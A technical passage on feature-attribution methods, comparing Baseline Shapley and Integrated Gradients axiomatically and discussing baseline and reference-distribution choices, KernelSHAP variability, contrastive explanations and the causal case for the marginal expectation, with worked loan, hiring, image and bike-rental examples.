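Both methods satisfy Shapley's four axioms when these are stated for the model $f$ instead of the value function $v$. Dummy then becomes the irrelevant-feature property, and symmetry means that two features get equal attributions if swapping them never changes $f$ and they have equal values in both $x$ and $r$. Additivity becomes linearity, which also covers weighted sums of models. Both methods also satisfy a fifth axiom, affine scale invariance. Changing a feature's units or zero point, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change the attributions if the model, the explained input and the baseline all change accordingly.

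More than one method satisfies these five axioms. For example, averaging Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients gives a third method that also satisfies all five and splits the debt score into 175 and 41. Choosing between the methods requires a further axiom.

Of the two methods, only Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity, which requires that if $f$ never falls as feature $i$ rises, raising $x_i$ never lowers the attribution of $i$. Baseline Shapley satisfies it because each credit it averages is the output with $x_i$ minus the output with $r_i$, and only the first depends on $x_i$. Integrated Gradients violates it when $f$ is the minimum of two features. At (0.5, 1), it gives feature 1 an attribution of 0.5. Raising feature 1 to 5 doubles the output but reduces the attribution of feature 1 to 0.

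The proportionality condition singles out Integrated Gradients. It requires the attributions to be proportional to the features' values when $f$ depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. The debts of 5 and 1 must therefore receive points in the ratio 5 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, as required, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46.

Neither axiom is obviously right, and each method's results depend on a choice made in preparing the data. For Baseline Shapley, the choice is how a quantity is divided into columns. If the bank debt appears as five loans of 1 thousand dollars each, all six debts are interchangeable and get 36 points each, so the bank's total rises from 170 to 180. Integrated Gradients gives the bank debt 180 points whether or not it is split.

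Integrated Gradients, however, depends on the scale used to record a feature. For $f = x_1^2 x_2$ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), it gives feature 1 two thirds of the credit. If $x_1$ is the side of a square plot of land and the data contain the plot's area instead, $z = x_1^2$, the model becomes $z x_2$ and the share falls to one half. Baseline Shapley gives one half in both cases because it evaluates the model only at the corners of the box, where each feature has either its baseline value or its value in the explained input. In the economics of cost sharing, this insensitivity to rescaling is called ordinality. Schut and colleagues suggest that this property might also distinguish Baseline Shapley for neural networks.

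Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, use products of powers to argue for Integrated Gradients. If the output is d₁¹⁰⁰d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the two features' distances above the baseline and both equal 2, Integrated Gradients gives feature 1 a share of 100/101. Baseline Shapley gives it 1/2, which they consider naive. However, returning either feature to its baseline value reduces the output to zero, so an equal split is a reasonable measure of what each feature's presence adds.

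Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients give the same attributions for many simple models. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, studied functions that combine an additive part, in which each term involves one feature, with a multilinear part, in which no term raises a feature to a power. They found that only one method satisfies a basic set of axioms for these functions, so Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients agree on them. For $x_1 x_2$, for example, both give each feature 1/2.

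### The reduction to cost sharing and its missing condition

Sundararajan and Najmi use results from cost sharing to prove that the extra axioms narrow the choice to one method. In a cost-sharing problem, $x_i$ is the amount of a service that customer $i$ demands and $f(x)$ is the cost of supplying everyone. Demands are never negative, the baseline is zero demand, and extra demand never lowers the cost. Economists had already characterized two ways to divide this cost. The Shapley–Shubik method corresponds to Baseline Shapley, and the Aumann–Shapley method corresponds to Integrated Gradients.

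An attribution problem can have any baseline, and its output can fall as a feature rises, so the proof converts it in two steps. First, affine scale invariance allows each feature to shift until its baseline value is 0, and to change sign if its explained value would otherwise be negative. Second, adding a steep enough linear function makes the model non-decreasing. For example, $f = x_1 x_2 - 2x_2$ falls as $x_2$ rises, but for features between 0 and 1 it is the difference of two non-decreasing functions:

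$$x_1 x_2 - 2x_2 = (x_1 x_2 + 2x_1) - (2x_1 + 2x_2)$$

By linearity, the attributions for $f$ are the attributions for the first function minus those for the second. Both functions define cost-sharing problems, so the economists' theorems should determine the attributions.

However, those theorems assume that nobody's share of the cost is negative. This makes sense for customers, but the conversion doesn't guarantee it for an attribution method. Lundstrom and colleagues give a one-feature counterexample, the method that assigns $f(r) - f(x)$. It satisfies linearity and affine scale invariance, but for $f(x) = x$ with baseline 0 and input 1, it assigns −1. The method is odd because it reverses the sign of every change and violates efficiency, but the reduction theorem doesn't exclude it.

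Another of their counterexamples does satisfy efficiency, along with linearity and dummy. For the function $x_1 x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and explained input (1, 0), it follows a path from (0, 0) up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). The output rises by 1 on the second step, which is attributed to feature 1, and falls by 1 on the third, which is attributed to feature 2. The attributions are therefore 1 and −1, even though the output is 0 at both ends and feature 2 has its baseline value in the explained input. This contradicts the original Integrated Gradients paper, which also relied on cost-sharing results and claimed that only paths without such backtracking satisfy these axioms.

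Lundstrom and colleagues fix this by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative attribution if moving features from their baseline values toward their explained values never lowers the output. They then prove the reduction for functions with bounded derivatives. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the result for Integrated Gradients to a broad class of neural networks, wherever the integral exists. Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies linearity, efficiency, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that proportionality seems more natural for dividing costs than for explaining models.

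Contrary to another claim in the original paper, the diagonal is not the only single path that treats symmetric features equally. A path can follow the diagonal when two features have matching values and leave it otherwise. Requiring affine scale invariance makes the diagonal the only such path, because the path must then keep the same shape for every baseline and explained input.

Baseline Shapley has had less attention. Schut and colleagues prove that it satisfies non-decreasing positivity. This property also rules out the −1.5 in the preprint's example, because the minimum never decreases on the way from (0, 0) to (5, 1). It is still an open question whether demand monotonicity singles out Baseline Shapley for neural networks, as it does for smooth cost functions.

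### Choosing the baseline

These theorems don't help the analyst choose a baseline, because the axioms hold for any baseline. The choice matters a great deal, because both methods give zero to any feature whose value in the explained input equals its baseline value. Integrated Gradients multiplies by $x_i - r_i$, which is then zero, and in Baseline Shapley, switching the feature between the two values doesn't change the model's output.

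If a bank has refused someone a loan, attributing the refusal to the applicant's age doesn't help them get one. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant in everything they can't change, so that only the other features, such as education, receive attributions. Age then gets zero attribution even if the model depends heavily on it, so an auditor looking for age discrimination would need a baseline with a different age.

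An all-zero baseline is a common default, but the meaning of zero can depend on an arbitrary choice of coding. Chen and colleagues explain one man's score under two equivalent linear models, one that codes men as 0 and another that codes them as 1. The all-zero baseline represents a man in the first model and a woman in the second, so his gender gets an attribution of 0 in the first and −10 in the second. Affine scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because it applies only if the baseline changes along with the coding, and here the baseline stays at zero.

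Setting every baseline feature to its average in the data solves the coding problem and works well for linear models. A person of average height, for example, gets an attribution of zero for height. But the average of a yes-or-no feature is usually a value no real person has, such as half male and half female. For categories like occupation, the average of the codes is meaningless.

### Images

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan recommend a baseline for which the model's score is close to zero, so that the attributions explain nearly the whole output. They add that the baseline should also contain no signal. Someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" is zero, but attributions that use this picture as the baseline might reflect the alterations. For photographs they use a black image, although they note that random noise also contains no objects.

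Every black pixel in the photograph equals the black baseline and gets zero attribution, so the map can't show that a network recognized a blackbird by its plumage. A white baseline has the same problem with white pixels. A blurred copy of the photograph avoids choosing a color, but it barely differs from the original in smooth areas such as a clear sky, so those areas get little attribution. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examines several such options and the assumptions built into each. One response is to average the attributions over several baselines, such as a black one and a white one.

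Schut and colleagues tried five baselines on a photograph of a toucan, a bird with both black and nearly white areas. They used black, white, noise, a blurred copy of the photograph, and an image of zeros after normalization, which is the average color in the training data rather than black. The network gave "toucan" a probability below 0.5% for all five, so they all passed the near-zero test, but their attribution maps differed.

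A common benchmark can't settle the matter either. The deletion test replaces an image's pixels in order of attribution, starting with the highest, and records how quickly the network's score drops. A smaller area under the resulting curve counts as better. But the test needs replacement pixels too, and Schut and colleagues found that the result depends on whether they match the baseline. These are the average areas for their fast approximation of Baseline Shapley on about 1,000 images:

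| Attribution baseline | Test replaces pixels with black | Test replaces pixels with white |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.011 | 0.183 |
| White | 0.172 | 0.011 |

For each of the five kinds of replacement pixel, the baseline of the same kind scored best. An analyst who used this test to choose a baseline would therefore just recover the assumption made in choosing the replacement pixels.

The approximation also did better than Integrated Gradients in the main comparison, with an area of 0.014 against 0.060 on the same network. This is weaker evidence for Baseline Shapley than it seems, because the deletion test and Baseline Shapley both feed the network mixtures of original and replacement pixels, which are the corners of the box. Integrated Gradients instead uses versions of the whole photograph at different brightnesses, which are arguably more realistic.

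### Text and hidden units

Language models turn each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The usual baseline for Integrated Gradients is an embedding of all zeros. Neither this baseline nor the points on the line between it and a real word's embedding correspond to words. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents the extreme case of an unimportant word. For a translation model, they zeroed every embedding except the markers for the start and end of the sentence. The method produced sensible results. It also showed that a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need had wrongly learned to treat the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

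Deleting words or replacing them with real ones keeps the input closer to ordinary text, but may change its meaning. Without "not", "the film was not good" becomes praise. The attribution to "not" then measures the difference between a bad review and a good one. That may be what the reader wants, but it isn't the difference between having a word and having no information about it. Some language models learn a special symbol for a hidden word during training, which comes closer to representing missing information. Other models have no equivalent.

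The same problem arises inside a network, when researchers want to know how much a hidden unit contributes to the output. The stand-in for the unit's activation, the number it passes on, can be zero, its average over a data set, or its value on some other input. Zero makes sense for the many units that output zero when they don't detect their feature, which is why Lundstrom and colleagues used it to switch off units in an image classifier. For a unit that outputs some other value when its feature is absent, zero is as arbitrary as the coding of gender. The average avoids this, but setting many units to their averages at once can create a combination that no input produces. Activations taken from another input do occur together, but they may not be consistent with the values of the units left unchanged, and the attribution becomes a comparison with that input.

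Integrated Gradients also extends to hidden units. The online essay *Interpretability* applies it to a layer's activations, along a straight line from a baseline activation to the actual one. Conductance instead keeps the baseline at the network's input. As the input moves from a black image to the photograph, each unit's activation changes, and the unit gets credit for the part of the output change that passes through it. The activation may rise and fall on the way, so the path through the hidden layer can backtrack even though the path through the inputs is straight. Lundstrom and colleagues ranked units by their average conductance and switched them off, starting with the highest. In a convolutional layer, which detects local patterns, accuracy fell much faster than when they switched off units at random. In a layer near the output, the order made little difference, probably because importance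 was spread evenly across the units.

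## Reference distributions and contrastive explanations

When no single baseline stands out, an analyst can use many of them and average the attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest this as a fallback and call it Random Baseline Shapley. Merrick and Taly, working in parallel, used the same idea to bring most of the existing Shapley methods under one definition. Their value function takes the stand-ins from a random reference input $R$:

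$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[ f(x_S, R_{\bar S}) \right]$$

The analyst chooses the reference distribution $D$. If $D$ is the distribution of the data, $v$ is the marginal expectation. KernelSHAP, a general-purpose algorithm in the SHAP package, estimates this expectation. If $D$ gives every possible input the same weight, the result is IME, the Ljubljana group's 2010 method. If $D$ contains only one input, the result is Baseline Shapley. Datta and colleagues had already allowed any replacement distribution in QII. Merrick and Taly's main addition was to show that the attributions split into separate comparisons, one for each reference.

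### An average of single comparisons

A single-reference game takes all its stand-ins from one reference input $r$, so its value function is $v_r(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$. Its Shapley values are the Baseline Shapley attributions with $r$ as the baseline. Merrick and Taly prove that the attributions for a reference distribution are the average of these:

$$\phi_i(v) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[ \phi_i(v_R) \right]$$

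To see why, suppose $D$ consists of references $r^1, \dots, r^m$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$. Then $v(S) = \sum_k p_k\, v_{r^k}(S)$ for every coalition $S$. The Shapley value is a weighted sum of the differences $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, with weights $w_S$ that depend only on the size of $S$. Substituting and changing the order of the sums gives

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_S w_S \sum_k p_k \left[ v_{r^k}(S \cup \{i\}) - v_{r^k}(S) \right] = \sum_k p_k\, \phi_i(v_{r^k})$$

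For a continuous distribution, an integral replaces the sum over references.

The proof works because the probabilities $p_k$ are the same for every coalition. The conditional expectation, however, averages only over inputs that match $x$ on $S$, so its weights change from one coalition to the next, and in general no single reference distribution can reproduce its attributions.

If a feature never changes the model's output, Baseline Shapley gives it zero attribution for every reference. Its average attribution is therefore also zero, so the irrelevant-feature property holds. This is true for any reference distribution, however strongly the feature correlates with features the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi note that linearity and demand monotonicity carry over from Baseline Shapley in the same way.

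For a linear model, the attributions have a simple formula. Switching feature $i$ from $r_i$ to $x_i$ changes the output by $\beta_i(x_i - r_i)$, whichever features have already switched, so this is the feature's attribution for reference $r$. Averaging over the references gives

$$\phi_i = \beta_i \left( x_i - \mathbb{E}[R_i] \right)$$

If the coefficient of age is 2 and the applicants are 45 years old on average, a 40-year-old gets −10 points for age. Only the averages of the references appear in the formula, so correlations among their features don't affect the result. The same is true of any model that adds up separate functions of the features, $f(x) = g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_n(x_n)$, where the attribution is $g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[g_i(R_i)]$. Correlations can matter only if the model combines features in some other way.

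### Two hiring models, four methods

Merrick and Taly compare the methods on a small version of the moving company example. Each model receives two yes-or-no features, whether the applicant is a man and whether he or she is a good lifter. One model hires every man, and the other hires only men who are good lifters.

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Output, men only | Output, men who lift |
|---|---|---|---|
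| Woman, poor lifter | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, good lifter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Man, poor lifter | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Man, good lifter | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The explained input is a man who is a good lifter, and both models hire him. There are only four possible references, and each gives a simple set of attributions:

| Reference | Men only: gender | Men only: lifting | Men who lift: gender | Men who lift: lifting |
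|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, poor lifter | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Woman, good lifter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Man, poor lifter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Man, good lifter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the averaging theorem, three of the four methods differ only in how they weight these rows. KernelSHAP weights each row by its share of the data, which gives weights of 0.1, 0, 0.4 and 0.5. For the second model, gender therefore gets 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05 and lifting gets 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.4 = 0.45. IME gives each row a weight of 1/4, so gender and lifting each get 1/8 + 1/4 = 0.375.

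Merrick and Taly describe QII as drawing each feature's value separately. Since 90% of the applicants are men and half are good lifters, the four combinations of gender and lifting ability have weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.45. Gender then gets an attribution of 0.05 × 1/2 + 0.05 = 0.075, and lifting gets 0.05 × 1/2 + 0.45 = 0.475.

SHAP's original definition uses the conditional expectation. All the good lifters in the data are men, so the coalition that keeps only lifting is worth 1 under both models. In the men-only model, keeping only gender is also worth 1, and the empty coalition is worth 0.9. Whichever feature comes first gets the difference of 0.1, so each feature averages 0.05. In the other model, the empty coalition is worth 0.5, and keeping only gender is worth 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 because five in nine men are good lifters. Gender adds 1/18 if it comes first and nothing if it comes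 second, for an average of 0.028. Lifting gets the remaining 0.472.

These are all the results, with the average output that each method uses for comparison:

| Method | Men only: average | Gender | Lifting | Men who lift: average | Gender | Lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (conditional) | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| KernelSHAP (data) | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
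| QII (separate draws) | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| IME (uniform) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

For the men-only model, conditional SHAP divides the credit equally between gender and lifting, which the model ignores. Merrick and Taly warn that this could make a model that discriminates purely by gender look only half as biased. The other three methods give lifting zero credit, as the irrelevant-feature property requires.

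### Drawing replacements together or separately

The QII row in this table does not match the method Datta and colleagues published in 2016, which takes all the replacement values for a set of features from the same record. But Merrick and Taly, Sundararajan and Najmi, and Covert and colleagues all classify QII as using the product of marginals, which means drawing each feature's replacement value separately.

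The 2016 definition gives a different answer for the man who is a good lifter. Redrawing his gender lowers the second model's average output by 0.1, from 1 to 0.9. Redrawing his lifting ability lowers it by 0.5. Redrawing both from one random applicant also lowers it by 0.5, because half of the applicants are men who are good lifters. Gender accounts for 0.1 if the analyst redraws it first and 0 if second, which averages to 0.05. Lifting ability accounts for 0.5 if redrawn first and 0.4 if second, which averages to 0.45. These match KernelSHAP's attributions, since QII for an individual outcome has the same Shapley values as the marginal expectation.

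With separate draws, redrawing both features loses 0.55 instead of 0.5, and the two features share the extra 0.05 equally. The difference comes from pairing one applicant's gender with another's lifting ability, which produces women who are good lifters, although the data contain none. The confusion may have come from a passage in the 2016 paper that describes the replacements as independent draws from the input's prior distribution, which could mean independent of the original values or of each other.

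Sundararajan and Najmi show the same difference with the product $x_1 x_2$ and data that contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), each with probability 1/2. If both values come from the same record, the average output is 0.5. If they come from separate records, both are 1 a quarter of the time, so the average is 0.25. The attributions for the input (1, 1) must therefore sum to 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, so each feature receives 0.25 in the first and 0.375 in the second.

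The difference between joint and separate draws can be modest on real data. Merrick and Taly trained a model to predict hourly bike rentals and compared the two. The average prediction was 151 rentals with joint draws and 141 with separate draws. For one hour with a prediction of 210, the attribution to temperature was 47 with joint draws and 50 with separate draws.

Sarpong and Commey recommend that every paper with Shapley attributions name the value function used. The name QII has come to stand for two different calculations, which suggests that authors should also give the formula.

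### Whether equal features should get equal attributions

In the model that hires men who are good lifters, the two features affect the output in the same way, and the explained applicant has a 1 for both. Only IME gives them equal attributions. Merrick and Taly regard the other methods' unequal attributions as artifacts of the data, because the features differ in how common they are, not in their effect on the output.

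Sundararajan and Najmi make the same objection with the function $x_1 + x_2$. The two features are independent, and each is either 1 or 2. The probability that $x_1 = 2$ is $p$, and the probability that $x_2 = 2$ is $q$. For the explained input (2, 2), the linear formula gives $x_1$ an attribution of $2 - (1 + p) = 1 - p$ and $x_2$ an attribution of $1 - q$. If $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.2$, these are 0.1 and 0.8. They consider this a violation of symmetry that could lead a reader to think the model treats the features differently. The marginal and conditional expectations both give this result because the features are independent.

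Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, find the same numbers sensible because the attributions are meant to explain why the output differs from its average. A feature value far from its own average contributes more to that difference, and one that is exactly average contributes nothing. They also point out that the attributions don't break Shapley's symmetry axiom, which concerns the value function. In the example, keeping only feature 1 has value $3 + q$ and keeping only feature 2 has value $3 + p$, so the two features are not interchangeable unless $p = q$.

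Both sides agree on the mathematics. Sundararajan and Najmi note that Random Baseline Shapley treats symmetric features equally if the reference distribution does too. The symmetry axiom for a single baseline similarly applies only when the two features have the same baseline value, so it's hard to see why equal attributions should be required when the references differ. Checking whether the model treats two features alike requires a different test, such as swapping their values and seeing whether the output changes.

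Another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples may seem more troubling. Suppose $x_1$ is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and we are explaining a prediction for which $x_1 = 2$. In the model $\sqrt{x_1} + x_2$, feature 1 gets an attribution of about 0.03. In the model $x_1 + x_2$, the output responds more strongly to feature 1 throughout its range, but the feature's attribution is zero because 2 is exactly its average. The reply by Janzing and colleagues applies here too, but the example shows why a small attribution is weak evidence that the model depends little on a feature.

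This matters to anyone who uses attributions to look for discrimination. Under the model that hires men who are good lifters, KernelSHAP gives the hired man's gender only 0.05, because few of the references are women. The model would reject a woman who was a good lifter, and KernelSHAP would give her gender −0.7 and her lifting ability 0.2. An auditor who examined only the men's explanations would badly underestimate the role of gender.

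### Formulating a contrastive question

Because the references matter so much, Merrick and Taly propose choosing them to fit the question. In their "formulate, approximate, and explain" procedure, the analyst formulates a question that names a comparison group, approximates the attributions using references from that group, and explains the results with a suitable summary.

The idea comes from Norm Theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller published in 1986. According to this theory, someone who asks why an event happened is implicitly comparing it with a more normal alternative, which depends on the context. Merrick and Taly give the example of grading software that awards a B+. The student probably wants to know why the work didn't get an A−, so the references should be submissions that got an A−. Using all submissions would mix in comparisons with much worse work.

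They tested the procedure on three real data sets. Each model was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, in which every new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones, and each used only five features. In the first case, a model trained on data from the lending platform Lending Club gave a borrower with a high income a default risk of 0.28. This was too high for approval if the lender accepted the 15% of applications with the lowest risk. (The supplementary table gives the size of the accepted group as 20%.) The attributions depended on the comparison group:

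| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Average risk of the group | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Recently opened accounts rank first in both columns, but they account for about three quarters of the difference from all applicants and only half of the difference from accepted ones. Credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio seem irrelevant in the first comparison and together contribute 0.07 in the second. Merrick and Taly argue that a rejected borrower wants the comparison with accepted applicants, because most applicants were rejected too. They don't explain why a high income should count against a borrower, though perhaps the accepted applicants earned even more.

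A poor choice of references can make an explanation almost useless. The second case used the Adult census data and a person with an unusually high level of education for whom the model nevertheless predicted a low probability of earning over $50,000. With uniform sampling, as in IME, capital gain had an attribution of −0.79 and no other feature's attribution exceeded 0.04 in size. The person had no capital gains, but neither did over 90% of the people in the data. A uniform draw from the whole range of possible gains is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every reference had gains and the average prediction was 0.82. With real people as references, the average was 0.24, capital gain had an attribution of −0.03, and marital status had the largest, at −0.10. Uniform sampling therefore gave the least relevant results here, although it had given the most even-handed ones in the hiring example.

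A contrastive question can also name a single reference. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) explains a home's predicted price by comparing it with one similar home, much as a human appraiser would. In one example, the home was 430 square feet smaller than the reference home, which lowered its predicted price by $27,000, and its traffic noise level was two units lower, which raised the predicted price by $38,000. Buyers and sellers can check the explanation against the two homes, though a different reference home would produce different figures.

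### Approximating with enough references

With a large comparison group, analysts usually draw a sample of references, which makes the attributions uncertain. The averaging theorem offers a simple way to measure this uncertainty. If the analyst computes the attributions separately for $N$ random references, each feature has $N$ values with a mean $\bar\phi_i$ and a standard deviation $s_i$. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the true average is

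$$\bar\phi_i \pm \frac{1.96\, s_i}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Computing the marginal expectation usually means averaging over the references first and then over the coalitions. This gives the same attributions as the reverse order, but only one number per feature, so the analyst can't see how much the attributions vary between references.

When there are many features, the analyst also has to sample the orders in which features join. Merrick and Taly show that the same formula can cover the error from sampling both references and orders. For each draw, the analyst picks a reference and, independently, one or more random orders, and computes the attributions from those alone. The formula applies to the resulting values if the estimate for each reference is unbiased (correct on average).

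The bike rental model shows how wide these intervals can be. The model predicted 210 rentals for 9 p.m. on a day in May 2012. With 100 random hours as references, the time of day had an attribution of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. The interval for whether it was a working day ran from −1 to 12. The sample was too small to tell whether either feature raised or lowered the prediction. With the whole test set of several thousand hours as references, the interval shrank to between 0.0 and 5.1 for the time of day and between 0.6 and 2.0 for the working day. Making an interval ten times narrower takes about a hundred times as many references, yet the official KernelSHAP software warned users who supplied more than 100.

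If the test set is the comparison group, using every hour in it leaves no sampling error, so the last two intervals make sense only if the test set represents a larger population of hours. A narrow interval also doesn't show whether the references suit the question, and the loan attributions in both columns above had intervals of less than ±0.001.

Studies still report uncertainty unevenly. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) points out that the early SHAP papers gave no valid confidence intervals. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how explanations change when users rerun SHAP with a fresh sample of 100 references. They kept the model and the explained input fixed, ran KernelSHAP five times and compared every pair of runs. For a neural network trained on a large credit data set, the top-ranked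 feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons. Results were steadier on two smaller data sets, where the usual top feature ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs.

The attributions changed little in these tests, but when several features have similar attributions, a small error can change their ranking. A person refused a loan who sees only the top three reasons might therefore get a different list from each run. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the method several times and reporting how much the results vary. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger samples gave more stable values and rankings, and it recommends using as many references as possible, perhaps the entire training set.

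Another common remedy is to replace the data with a small number of cluster centers, each weighted by the size of its cluster. This greatly reduces the variation between runs, but it also changes the reference distribution, so the results can be stable yet differ from those for the full data. Hwang and colleagues compared the top three features from each approach with those from the full training data. For a decision tree on the same credit data, the top three differed substantially in 89% of comparisons with cluster centers and 6% with random samples of the same size.

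### Explaining more than the average

Even a precise average can hide what a feature does. In the bike example, the time of day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals, compared with 47 for temperature. But when Merrick and Taly looked at the references one by one, the time of day had the largest attribution in more than 60% of the comparisons. Its attributions were strongly positive for some references and strongly negative for others, so they nearly canceled out in the average.

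They suggest checking the spread of the attributions before relying on the mean. If the spread is large, the analyst can present a few typical comparisons or sort the references into groups with similar attributions. Merrick and Taly did the latter with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and chose five groups for each model. For the bike rentals, the groups were:

| Share of references | Average prediction | Time of day | Temperature |
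|---|---|---|---|
| 27.6% | 28 | 140 | 32 |
| 32.5% | 131 | 31 | 38 |
| 16.5% | 128 | −57 | 107 |
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 | 14 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 | 58 |
| All | 151 | 3 | 47 |

The 9 p.m. hour raises the prediction by 140 rentals compared with the quietest group of hours and lowers it by 247 compared with the busiest. Both figures are more useful than the average of 3, because hardly any actual comparison gives a value close to 3. By the averaging theorem, the average of the groups' attributions, weighted by group size, equals the overall attributions.

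The rejected loan has a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The borrower's debt-to-income ratio had an average attribution of zero when all applicants were used as references. But it raised the predicted risk by 0.04 relative to one group, about a quarter of the applicants, and lowered it by 0.06 relative to another, about a seventh.

In the census example, more than half of the references formed a group that closely resembled the person whose prediction was being explained. Their average prediction was 0.04 and all the attributions were close to zero, so this group explains little about the low score. Another group, with 4.4% of the references, had an average prediction of 0.99 and an attribution of −0.70 for capital gain. Uniform sampling had exaggerated this pattern until it made up almost the entire explanation. Education had an average attribution of −0.01 overall, but 0.08 in a group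 with 28% of the references and −0.47 in one with 2.1%.

The number of groups is a matter of judgment, and Merrick and Taly say they chose five arbitrarily. Using more groups is more precise but makes the results harder to read. The algorithm sorts references by their attributions, not by what a person would consider a natural comparison, so an analyst has to work out what the members of each group have in common. If a group is relevant, the analyst can return to the first step and use it as the comparison group for a new question.

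## The causal argument for the marginal expectation

Lundberg and Lee treated the marginal expectation as an approximation to the conditional one, but Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectation is the correct definition. In their view, explaining a program's output means working out what happens when someone sets its inputs, and setting a value has different consequences from observing it.

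### Observing a value and setting it

A low barometer reading is a sign of rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't make it rain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. In his notation, $\mathbb{E}[\text{rain} \mid \text{reading} = \text{low}]$ is the average rainfall on days when the reading happens to be low, and $\mathbb{E}[\text{rain} \mid do(\text{reading} = \text{low})]$ is the average rainfall if something forces the reading to be low.

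The do-operator needs a causal model, in which one equation for each variable gives its value in terms of its direct causes and chance. *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) defines the operation $do(X = x)$ as replacing the equation for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaving all the other equations alone. In the example, air pressure determines both the reading and the rain, so forcing the reading changes neither the pressure nor the rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as any causal process that comes from outside in the right way, so it doesn't have to be a human action.

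Janzing and colleagues use an example with three features, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, that share a hidden common cause and together determine an outcome $Y$. Setting $X_1$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1)] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_1, x_2, x_3]\; p(x_2, x_3)\, dx_2\, dx_3$$

Observing $X_1 = x_1$ would change the distribution of the other two features from $p(x_2, x_3)$ to $p(x_2, x_3 \mid x_1)$, because the observed value carries information about the features' common cause. The observed difference in $Y$ would then include some of the influence of $X_2$ and $X_3$. Setting $X_1$ breaks its link with $X_2$ and $X_3$, but these two stay correlated with each other. The causal argument therefore supports drawing all the replacement values from one record, but not drawing them from the product of marginals, which treats $X_2$ and $X_3$ as independent.

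### Setting the inputs of a program

The argument for the marginal expectation has three premises:

1. The question is how the program turns its inputs into an output. How the features affect each other in the outside world is a separate matter.
2. The program's inputs are distinct from the real features they record. The number in a loan program's income field is normally the applicant's income, but someone could type in a different number.
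3. Overwriting some inputs leaves the others alone, so these keep the joint distribution they have in the data.

It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

where $Y$ is now the program's output. The right-hand side is the marginal expectation, which is why many authors call it interventional. The only causal knowledge this requires is that a program's inputs cause its output. The analyst doesn't need to know whether education affects income or the other way round.

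Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal expectation, which the SHAP software computed, was the right choice and that the theory behind the software was wrong. They wanted to discourage researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation better, because the conditional expectation lacks the irrelevant-feature property. They credit Datta and colleagues with the main ideas, at least implicitly, and mention that TreeExplainer, the SHAP package's tool for tree models, had by then been changed to match their view. The marginal version has since become the usual one, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls it the most common value function.

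### Experiments on linear models

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two expectations numerically. They first simulated Gaussian data with three features. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew new correlations, new coefficients and a new input to explain, but kept one coefficient at zero. A second simulation had ten features, three of them with zero coefficients. The conditional distributions of Gaussian data have an exact formula, so errors can't come from estimating those distributions poorly.

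The other experiment used 10,299 records of smartphone measurements collected to recognize people's activities. In each of 1,000 runs, the researchers picked four of the 561 features at random and trained a linear model to predict one of them from the other three. They estimated the conditional expectation by giving more weight to records that resembled the input being explained.

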